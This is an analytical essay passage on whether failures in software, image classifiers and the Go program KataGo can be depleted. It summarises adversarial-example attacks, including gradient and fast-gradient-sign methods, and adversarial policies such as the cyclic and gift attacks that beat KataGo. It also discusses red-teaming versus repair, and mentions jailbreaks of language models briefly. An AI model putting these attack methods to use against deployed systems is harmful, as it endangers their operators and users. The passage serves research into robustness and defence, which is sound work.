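Some authors doubt that software defects are finite. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could build another that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of program behavior that some programs have and others lack. "Never breaks its security policy" is one such property, so no general method can certify every safe program or list every vulnerability in every unsafe one.

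One reply is that real computers have limited memory, so someone could in principle check every state. Spring answers that a program with a network connection has, in effect, unlimited input, because the connection limits only how fast data arrives. Even a modest isolated program has far too many states to search. He finds no reason to think that undiscovered vulnerabilities "are not essentially unlimited in practice", and he advises organisations to spend on fast patching and systems that survive break-ins.

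The theorems are correct, but they only rule out a method that works for every program. Engineers can still prove particular things about particular programs, as Spring acknowledges. He also wrongly treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable". The set of programs that eventually stop is countable, although no program can decide in every case which ones belong to it. Most importantly for whether bugs can run out, a program can have infinitely many bad inputs but only finitely many faults. An attacker could exploit Heartbleed by sending OpenSSL endlessly many different messages, and one added check stopped them all.

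That last reply is much weaker for a trained model, whose failures do not trace back to a line of code. Spring also points out that whether something is a vulnerability depends on the owner's policy. A server that answers queries from anyone may be working as intended or badly configured. Likewise, a chat assistant's list of failures can grow as soon as its developer decides that it should refuse something new.

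Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos try to settle the question with the self-extending program mentioned earlier, which has 11 + 5k vulnerabilities after k runs. They anticipate the complaint that all the generated memory overflows come from the same careless copying instruction. They answer that, under the official numbering rules, the same mistake counts separately in separate components, and that a programmer can repair each component without touching the others. They also address the complaint that they planted the vulnerabilities on purpose, replying that a proof of existence does not depend on motive. On a real machine the run counter would stop at about two billion, which still allows some 10.7 billion vulnerabilities.

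None of this shows that an ordinary program has unlimited holes. Firefox does not generate new vulnerable modules when someone opens it. Even for the constructed program, the number of faults depends on how one counts. If all the failures that one edit would prevent count as one fault, the program has at most 16 faults, namely the 11 original holes and the five templates from which it generates the rest. Correcting a template would prevent every future hole of that type.

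### New code and faulty repairs

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, puts replenishment into an equation. Let U be the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities in a system. Then

dU/dt = η − d − χ

where η is the rate at which new code and configuration changes introduce vulnerabilities, d is the rate at which people discover them, and χ is the rate at which they disappear undiscovered, for instance because someone deletes the code. Faghani makes d proportional to the stock. In simplified notation, d = k·s·U, where s is the rate at which ordinary searchers find any one hole and k is the factor by which AI speeds them up.

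If η is zero, discovery eventually empties the pool. If η is positive and χ is negligible, U settles where discovery balances introduction, at U = η/(k·s). A tool that searches 20 times as fast therefore leaves a twentieth of the stock in the long run, but the long-run rate of discovery is η with any tool. Faghani calibrated none of this on real systems, so the equation clarifies the argument but is not evidence for either side. It also shows that developers can reduce the long-run stock by lowering η. Mozilla plans to do this by scanning each change as programmers submit it, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026).

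Repairs can fail as well. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by NIST researchers and not yet peer-reviewed, cites a study in which about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. There is less evidence on fixes that cause new problems. OpenAI reported that it had to roll back 0.53 per cent of the fixes from a repair service it runs for partner companies, but a rollback happens only when somebody notices the problem. On one benchmark, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while writing patches.

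Such rates barely slow depletion. If each repair leaves or creates r holes on average, clearing N holes takes N/(1 − r) repairs. At r = 0.07, a pool of 1,000 holes needs about 1,075 repairs. The pool stops shrinking only if r reaches one, and software appears to be far below that. For a global update to a model, r could be small or could exceed one.

Mozilla also made a repair that prevented more than the reported bugs. Outside researchers had several times escaped from Firefox's sandbox, the restricted process in which it runs each website, by tampering with the shared objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Rather than fix each report separately, Mozilla froze those objects by default, and in 2026 its engineers saw the AI search repeatedly try this route and fail. This was class elimination, which memory-safe languages also achieve for a larger family of bugs.

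### A surge that fits both readings

Firefox is only one program, but Lbath and colleagues looked at public vulnerability records as a whole. The number of new records from January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. The share rated critical or high rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in July to October 2026. In those four months, severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. That figure covers only records where the bug's age is known, which is most of those for the Linux kernel but 2 to 3 per cent of the others. In the code they could date, Lbath and colleagues saw "no sign of exhaustion so far".

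They are cautious about the cause because few records name the tool behind a discovery. In 2026, records naming an AI system made up only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of each quarter's total. The number of people and organisations credited with finds also rose 2.6-fold, while the number of credited records rose 2.1-fold. Rescorla's problem of unmeasured search effort therefore applies here too.

People who expect the supply of bugs to run out can read the surge as better tools reaching a backlog that built up over decades, with the numbers falling once defenders have worked through it. People who doubt that the supply will run out can read the surge as proof that years of audits barely touched it. Faghani's equation shows why early counts cannot show which reading is right. Suppose that before 2026, developers introduce 20 holes a month into each of two programs, and searchers find 20 a month in each.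 The first program has 2,000 undiscovered holes. The second has 200,000, each a hundred times harder to find than those in the first. Then a new model makes everyone search 20 times as fast.

| Months after the new model | Program with 2,000 holes: holes left | Found per month | Program with 200,000 holes: holes left | Found per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 400 | 200,000 | 400 |
| 6 | 670 | 134 | 197,700 | 395 |
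| 12 | 270 | 54 | 195,500 | 391 |
| 36 | 100 | 20 | 186,800 | 374 |

Both surges start at 400 a month, close to what Mozilla fixed in April. If nothing else changes, the programs differ clearly after six months. But if a better model doubles the search speed at month six, the smaller pool yields about 270 a month and could look like a large pool that is hardly shrinking. Firefox's rough figure of 330 a month in late October fits either a very large supply or a smaller one searched with tools that improve every few months.

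The table assumes that Mozilla fixes the bugs it finds, but bugs found in other projects often go unfixed. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers fixed only 5 to 26 per cent of the reports sent in bulk to outside projects. Finding a vulnerability without fixing it does not reduce the number that remain, and may make it more dangerous than before. Pesoli and colleagues similarly expect the limit on defenders to shift from finding bugs to reviewing and shipping fixes.

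One recent case is some evidence for depletion, since different searchers may tend to find the same flaws. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, a coincidence similar to the discovery of Heartbleed. One such case cannot show how common rediscovery is, but researchers can count rediscoveries, and they would learn more about how many flaws remain from that count than from another record month of fixes.

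The Firefox case weakly supports the view that trained models' failures do not run out. Mozilla's hope of running out of defects depends on code that people can understand piece by piece and on repairs that usually stay where programmers put them, and both conditions hold less well for models. The support is weak because Mozilla's claim is still unproven even for Firefox, and because the case does not measure how many failures remain after a model is repaired.

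## Image classifiers: errors in a continuous input space

An image classifier differs from a program like Firefox in its inputs as well as in how developers repair it. A digital photograph is a long list of brightness values, and researchers usually treat the input space as *continuous*, meaning that each value can change by any small amount. Every image has neighbours that look identical to it, and researchers can measure the distance between any two images.

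An image classifier's failures fill regions of a continuous input space. To study whether failures are running out, researchers therefore estimate what share of the inputs these regions cover and how far a typical image is from their edge, rather than counting failures.

Continuity also helps the attacker. Developers train a classifier by gradient descent. They calculate how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the error, then adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce it. An attacker can make the same calculation for the pixels and adjust them to increase the error, so anyone who can train a classifier can also attack it. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini says this surprised him, because nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled program to find its bugs. People have to find those bugs one by one.

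### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network choose that label. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on several kinds of network. Random noise caused far fewer errors. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one network got every digit wrong after the deliberate changes, but still got half right with random noise about sixteen times as large, which made the digits hardly readable.

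Szegedy and colleagues also split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They designed changes to fool a network trained on one half, then enlarged them slightly and tested them on a network trained on the other half. The changes fooled the second network 43 per cent of the time when made for one network design and 22 per cent when made for another. Random noise of the same size caused errors in under 3 per cent of cases, so the failures were not just accidents of one training run. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but "dense (much like the rational numbers)", in the mathematical sense rather than Geer's, so that one lies near almost every image.

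In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation for these errors. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n values by a small amount ε, in whichever direction pushes the total toward the wrong answer, and the weights have average size m, the total changes by ε·m·n. For an image with 150,000 values, a shift of 0.007 of the full brightness range leaves each pixel looking the same but changes the total by 1,050·m, as much as moving 1,050 of the values all the way from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same attack.

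Their *fast gradient sign method*, which needs only one gradient calculation and one step, made a network misclassify 89.4 per cent of altered MNIST digits. When they trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, the figure fell to 17.9 per cent. This was an early form of *adversarial training*, which is still the main repair for image classifiers.

### A small failure region on a sphere

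In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether adversarial examples need any special cause beyond a few ordinary errors. They built a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in a 500-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on.

"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) describes a network trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. A gradient-based search still found errors, even though it kept each altered point on its own sphere so that the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, these errors were an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were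 1.25 apart.

In high dimensions, a classifier's errors can be rare and still lie close to most points. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong. These errors are as far as possible from the average point when they form a single round cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface begins about 78 degrees of latitude from the equator. In 500 dimensions it begins only about 6 degrees away, because almost all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator. Each coordinate of a random point follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. A cap containing the top 1 per cent therefore begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.104. A typical point sits near height zero, so it is about 0.104 from the cap.

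The general formula for the greatest possible average distance to an error is

d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above which a fraction μ of a bell curve lies. For the unit sphere in 500 dimensions it gives these values:

| Error rate | Greatest average distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.213 |
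| 1 in 100 million | 0.251 |

Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, at best doubles how far an attacker has to move an input to cause an error.

The theorem establishes only how the distance scales with the error rate and the dimension. The numerical values come from the bell-curve approximation, which Gilmer and colleagues checked by sampling a million points and measuring their distances to real caps. Their proof sketch has an extra factor of √2, which would raise all the distances by 41 per cent without changing their ratios, but the sampled distances agree with the smaller values.

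Repairing errors on the sphere is quite different from removing faults from a finite list. If a program has 100 equally easy-to-find faults, fixing 99 of them makes an attacker search 100 times as long to find one. On the sphere, removing 99 per cent of the failure region, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, moves the nearest error at most 60 per cent further away. An attacker who tried points at random would also need 100 times as many attempts, but an attacker with gradients doesn't need to guess. Her main constraint is how far she can alter an input before somebody notices, and repairs do little to increase the alteration she needs.

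Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and plotted error rate against distance. All three designs came close to the theoretical limit, so on this problem the only way to make a network much more robust is to reduce its error rate.

But the error rate can reach exactly zero, and then the bound no longer applies. One of the designs was a small network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so Gilmer and colleagues could check every direction by calculation. It learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples when trained on unlimited data. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong in more than 300 of the 500 directions.

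They also trained this network starting from a perfect boundary. Its average loss, which training minimises, kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. This is a clear small-scale case of a global update creating new failures.

### Bugs or features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from the data. They define a *feature* as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label y, so that the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed every image, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is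 *non-robust*. It helps the classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class with a change that nobody sees.

Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real data. They took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, and labeled it with that class. For example, they changed a picture of a dog imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat" in the new training set. To a person, nearly all the labels in this set look wrong.

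Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained normally and 10 per cent for guessing. In a stricter version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, for example labelling every dog as a cat, so that the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label. The network was still right 43.7 per cent of the time. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained information that networks can use to recognise real cats.

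This also explains the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues observed. Networks trained separately on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so one attack can fool many of them. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on her own network and use it on one that she cannot inspect. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay that compares adversarial examples with bugs in hastily written software, points out that separately written programs would be unlikely to contain the same bug.

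If this account is right, fixing errors one by one will not use them up. The errors come from signals that help the classifier, so a new classifier trained on the same data would probably learn those signals again. In software, new code is needed to replenish the supply of bugs, but retraining on the original data would be enough to bring back a classifier's errors.

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to construct a version of the training set containing mainly robust features. A classifier trained on that set in the ordinary way had good accuracy both on normal images and under attack. Changing the data can therefore remove many errors at once, which looks more like eliminating a class of bugs than patching individual ones.

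### Objections to the feature account

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images contained faint traces of robust features. When the new labels were random, he reached 23.5 per cent accuracy using robust features alone, so they could explain some of the result. For the stricter version he reached only 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, and he concluded that the feature account probably explains most of that result.

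Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the answer depends on how the attacker searches. He altered images so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. The altered images fooled their target 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, whereas images from the usual attack fooled a new network 52.1 per cent of the time. When he repeated the mislabelled-training experiment with his images, the new network classified only 2.5 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. The altered images contained no useful signal, so they were errors specific to one network.

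Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile features. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training early gave a robust network. Better training can remove errors of this kind, so they could more plausibly run out.

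Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that both kinds of error exist but claimed that fixing the bugs will not end the problem while the fragile features remain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only in supervised classification, where the network learns from labelled images, and argues that a truly useful feature should also help under other kinds of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the errors to superposition, in which a network packs more features into its layers than they have room to keep apart.

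The feature account is well supported as a partial explanation, because the stricter experiment held up under Goh's check and nobody in this exchange disputed that the usual attacks exploit useful signals. It is much less clear what share of all adversarial examples the account explains. Nakkiran found adversarial examples that exploit no useful signal as soon as he looked for them, which suggests they are common too.

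### Training on whole neighbourhoods

Unlike patching, adversarial training doesn't depend on somebody reporting a failure. For every training image, the developer searches for the most damaging change within a limit, then adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. If the search works well, the network learns to classify every version of the image within that limit correctly. With ten gradient steps per image, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

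Researchers measure *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The standard test since 2020 has been AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still calls it the most reliable.

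Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack avoids Rescorla's problem of unmeasured search effort. The attack applies the same search effort to every classifier, so a rise in robust accuracy is mostly due to a more robust classifier, unless the classifier's design happens to make AutoAttack miss errors.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four fast methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The best reached 76 per cent robust accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 2 levels, 62 per cent at 4 levels and 42 per cent at 8. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89 to 80 per cent as the limit rose. A network trained at 8 levels with Goodfellow's one-step attack learned to resist that attack but no stronger one. It classified 85 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but none under AutoAttack.

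More training data and larger models give better results. One method from 2024 added 20 million synthetic images, according to *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), which is 400 times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with both model and dataset size but levels off near 90 per cent, a figure that describes the trend and not the score of a particular classifier. Part of the remaining gap comes from changes large enough to fool people as well, which should not count as classifier errors.

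By Carlini's account, projecting the early progress forward in 2020 would have suggested about 90 per cent robust accuracy within a few years. About four years later, he reported that progress had stalled, after more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples. Some of the defences in those papers did not work. One, from a leading security conference, supposedly became more accurate under attack. When Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, the defence's accuracy fell from 92 to 5 per cent.

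Carlini also suggested that the researchers may have chosen too hard a problem by letting the attacker see the entire model and change any pixel. But the plateau is the field's closest thing to a direct test of depletion, and it is evidence against depletion. Developers could find failures automatically and train on as many as they could, yet most classifiers still had errors within a few brightness levels of many images.

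### How much of the contrast with software survives

The size of the input space cannot explain the difference between programs and image classifiers, because even a 16-byte message to a program has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Stored images are discrete too, since each brightness value is one of 256 levels, although the number of possible CIFAR-10 images still has about 7,400 digits. One difference is that Heartbleed's many bad inputs all passed through one piece of code, whereas nobody has found such a common point for a classifier's failures. Another is that a classifier's output changes smoothly with its input, so an attacker can tell which changes to an image move it toward an error.

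Real images are also not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others. They could therefore construct an imaginary failure region that covers 1 per cent of the digits yet lies at an average distance of 6.59, so no theorem as strong as the one for spheres can hold for MNIST. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7 per cent and an average distance of only 1.3. Another group's adversarially trained network had twice the error rate and an estimated distance of 5.0, although Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller.

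Robustness on MNIST can therefore improve a lot even if ordinary errors do not fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Even on the spheres, the difficulty of resisting attack depends on the method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that compares a new point with the training data. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41·r apart, so the distance is about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. A small change to a point cannot close the gap between these distances, so the classifier is almost perfect even under attack. This is consistent with the theorem, because the classifier makes almost no errors. However, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial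 Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness is typical of the networks most often used for images, so a solution on spheres may not help in practice.

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token by a hundredth, as they could a pixel value. Carlini thought this might make defence considerably easier, since a prompt has perhaps a thousand tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 100,000, while an image can have a million continuous values. But he expected defences to be much harder to check, because attackers can't use the simple gradient search that works on images, and nobody has a precise formula for whether a model gave instructions for a bomb. He could test an image defence in two days and knew of nobody who could do the same for a language model. Language models might have fewer errors than image classifiers,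 but a shortage of reported jailbreaks would be weaker evidence of this than a shortage of reported attacks would be for an image classifier.

An attacker may also ignore the model's errors. Schneier argued in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that most attacks would target the ordinary software around a model. For example, someone who wants a scanner to mistake a gun for a turtle can break into the computer and swap the labels. He also compared the field with cryptography in the 1990s, when researchers regularly broke new ciphers until the science matured. Carlini's plateau suggests that robust image classification had not matured in the same way several years later.

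For image classifiers, this evidence strengthens the case that the supply of errors is not being depleted. The support is strong where developers fix errors one at a time, because the useful but fragile signals remain in the data and the distance to the nearest error barely changes as the failure region shrinks. It is only moderate where they use adversarial training, which removes errors across whole neighbourhoods but has so far left many. For language models the support is weak, since their inputs are discrete and the sphere theorem does not apply to them.

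## The Go program KataGo: retraining against one losing strategy after another

The plateau in image classification appears in results from many teams working on different networks. Work on KataGo, a program that plays Go, is closer to the find-and-fix loop of software. Researchers attacked one family of networks, retrained it against the attack and attacked it again. They also recorded how much computation each side used, so Rescorla's problem of unmeasured search effort is much smaller here.

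In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure looks ahead from those suggestions. KataGo's strength depends on the number of *visits*, roughly the positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

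Go should be an easy game in which to make a trained model robust, because an attacker can only make legal moves and a program can resist attack without playing worse in ordinary games.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network solely to beat KataGo. This network played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not read the parameters.

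The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training for the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The rule barely affected ordinary play, but it introduced a new vulnerability.

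They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo evaluates as safe until it is too late to save them. This *cyclic attack* beat the unpatched program in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, an estimated 10 to 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

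The attacker ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, a beginner, beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games, copied its method without a computer's help, and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat anyone.

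### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's creator, began retraining it against the cyclic attack. He selected positions that showed the weakness and started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from them. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the retrained network when KataGo used search.

Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The attacker still used a ring, but in a different part of the board.

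Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Another cyclic attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. A different attacker found a new kind of weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot recover because of a rule against repeating positions. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play, but it worked much less well when KataGo searched further.

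Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May the cyclic attacker's win rate had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent and the gift attacker's from 91 to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's retraining used few examples, so Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

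With a moderate amount of search, each new version usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games against the old attackers. Its ordinary play became slightly weaker, and the original KataGo won 66 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits.

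But the attacker trained in the ninth round beat the final version in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker outside the nine rounds, using about 5 per cent of the computation spent on the defended program. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

### A different architecture

KataGo's networks are convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that this local processing might cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which lets every part of the board directly influence every other part. With enough search, it played at the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

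The original cyclic attacker won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, without having trained against it. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and grew as the program became stronger. Since a transformer has the weakness too, the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses.

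The main results for the three defences are below. The attacker's share of computation includes the computation used for any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defended program | Earlier attackers' win rate | New attack | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 0% (original attacker) | Gift, new in kind | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
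| Same | 0% (original attacker) | Cyclic variant | 65% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 3% (cyclic), 0% (gift) | Cyclic variant | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |
| Nine rounds | A few per cent | Cyclic variant | 42% at 65,536 visits | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | Cyclic variant | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer had very little training, 563 GPU-days against more than 20,000 for the others.

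### What a depletion curve would look like

To measure depletion, a researcher could fix a target, such as an attacker that wins half its games at 4,096 visits, and record the computation needed to reach it after each repair. Suppose KataGo had N losing strategies, all equally easy to find, and each repair removed one. After k repairs, finding the next strategy would take N/(N − k) times as much computation as finding the first. With ten strategies, the computation would double after five repairs and be ten times as high after nine. With a thousand, nine repairs would raise it by less than 1 per cent.

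Tseng and colleagues stopped training some attackers when progress slowed or the budget ran short, so the attackers did not all reach the same target. The compute used in each round therefore has to be considered alongside how much search by KataGo the attacker learned to play against.

| Round | Defender's GPU-days | Attacker's GPU-days | Most visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
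| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The attacker did use more computation in later rounds, though the increase was uneven. In round nine it used more than four times as much as in round one, and it trained against KataGo with half as much search. Taken at face value, a fourfold increase fits a pool of eleven or twelve equally easy-to-find strategies, with two or three left after round nine.

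That estimate is probably too low. Each attacker started from its predecessor, so it began with a strategy that KataGo had just practised against. Tseng and colleagues think that several of the middle attackers got stuck refining the first approach that partly worked. The ninth attacker beat the versions that had seemed resistant in rounds five, six and eight, even at 4,096 visits. After 500 GPU-days, the attacker trained outside the nine rounds won over 60 per cent of games at a low search setting of 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had managed against the unrepaired KataGo.

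Wu's own retraining does not appear to have increased the compute needed to beat KataGo either. Tseng and colleagues started from the same earlier attacker both times, and needed 1,098 GPU-days to reach a 65 per cent win rate against the December 2023 network but only 293 to reach 75 per cent against the May 2024 network. They attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier run, and do not think KataGo had become easier to beat.

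The best evidence that retraining made KataGo harder to attack comes from games in which it searched heavily before each move. Two attackers trained outside the nine rounds won 81 and 91 per cent of games against the retrained program at 512 visits per move, but only about 5 per cent at 4,096. Against the program before retraining, the original attacker had quickly succeeded at high search as well.

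Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. KataGo's defenders are in the position of Anderson's Brian. They can remove a known strategy in a few dozen GPU-days, but finding it first takes hundreds, and an attacker needs only one strategy that they missed.

### One weakness or many

Apart from the early trick with passing, nearly every successful attack was cyclic. Tseng and colleagues call them different versions of one class of attack, whereas FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the project, described several of them as "qualitatively new" in its summary, *Beyond the Board*. The differences hardly matter to a person, since anyone who knows how to stop one cyclic attack can almost certainly stop the rest. KataGo, however, learned to handle the rings it had practised against but still misjudged rings of a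 slightly different shape.

How close KataGo is to running out of weaknesses therefore depends on how we count them. Wang's and Tseng's teams trained 18 attackers between them: 16 cyclic ones, one that used the passing trick and one that used the gift. A standard estimate of the missing mass divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations, which gives 2/18, or 11 per cent. But 14 of these attackers started from a cyclic one. Of the other four, two found a cyclic attack, one found the passing trick and one found the gift, so the same estimate gives 50 per cent, though from a tiny sample. If each variant counts as its own kind, almost every kind was seen once and the estimate is close to 100 per cent.

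The nearest equivalent in software is an incomplete fix, which lets a vulnerability return in a slightly different form. Such fixes were a small minority in the study that Lbath and colleagues cite, but every defence the KataGo researchers tested against the cyclic attack was incomplete. A programmer who sees a vulnerability return can also look for the cause the variants share and correct it once.

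Wang and colleagues looked for such a cause inside the network. They compared its internal signals on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The signals diverged sharply in a few channels of one layer, and Wu's retraining had changed the same channels. No one in these studies came closer to locating a fault in KataGo. But the channels may only carry the effect of an error made earlier in the network, and Wang and colleagues did not try to repair the weakness by editing them.

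New attacks on KataGo might keep appearing because retraining creates new weaknesses, as a faulty patch does, or because it leaves many old ones untouched. The ninth attacker also beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, so the weakness it used was probably there before most of the repairs. The gift attack is less clear evidence, because it won no games against two other programs that Tseng and colleagues tested, but Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that KataGo had many weaknesses before the repairs and that the repairs added few.

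### Later evidence and the limits of the case

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the attacks, asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that retraining could remove, or so many errors that there would always be another to exploit. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, since each known attack was easy to defend against. They also suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has since moved to larger ones.

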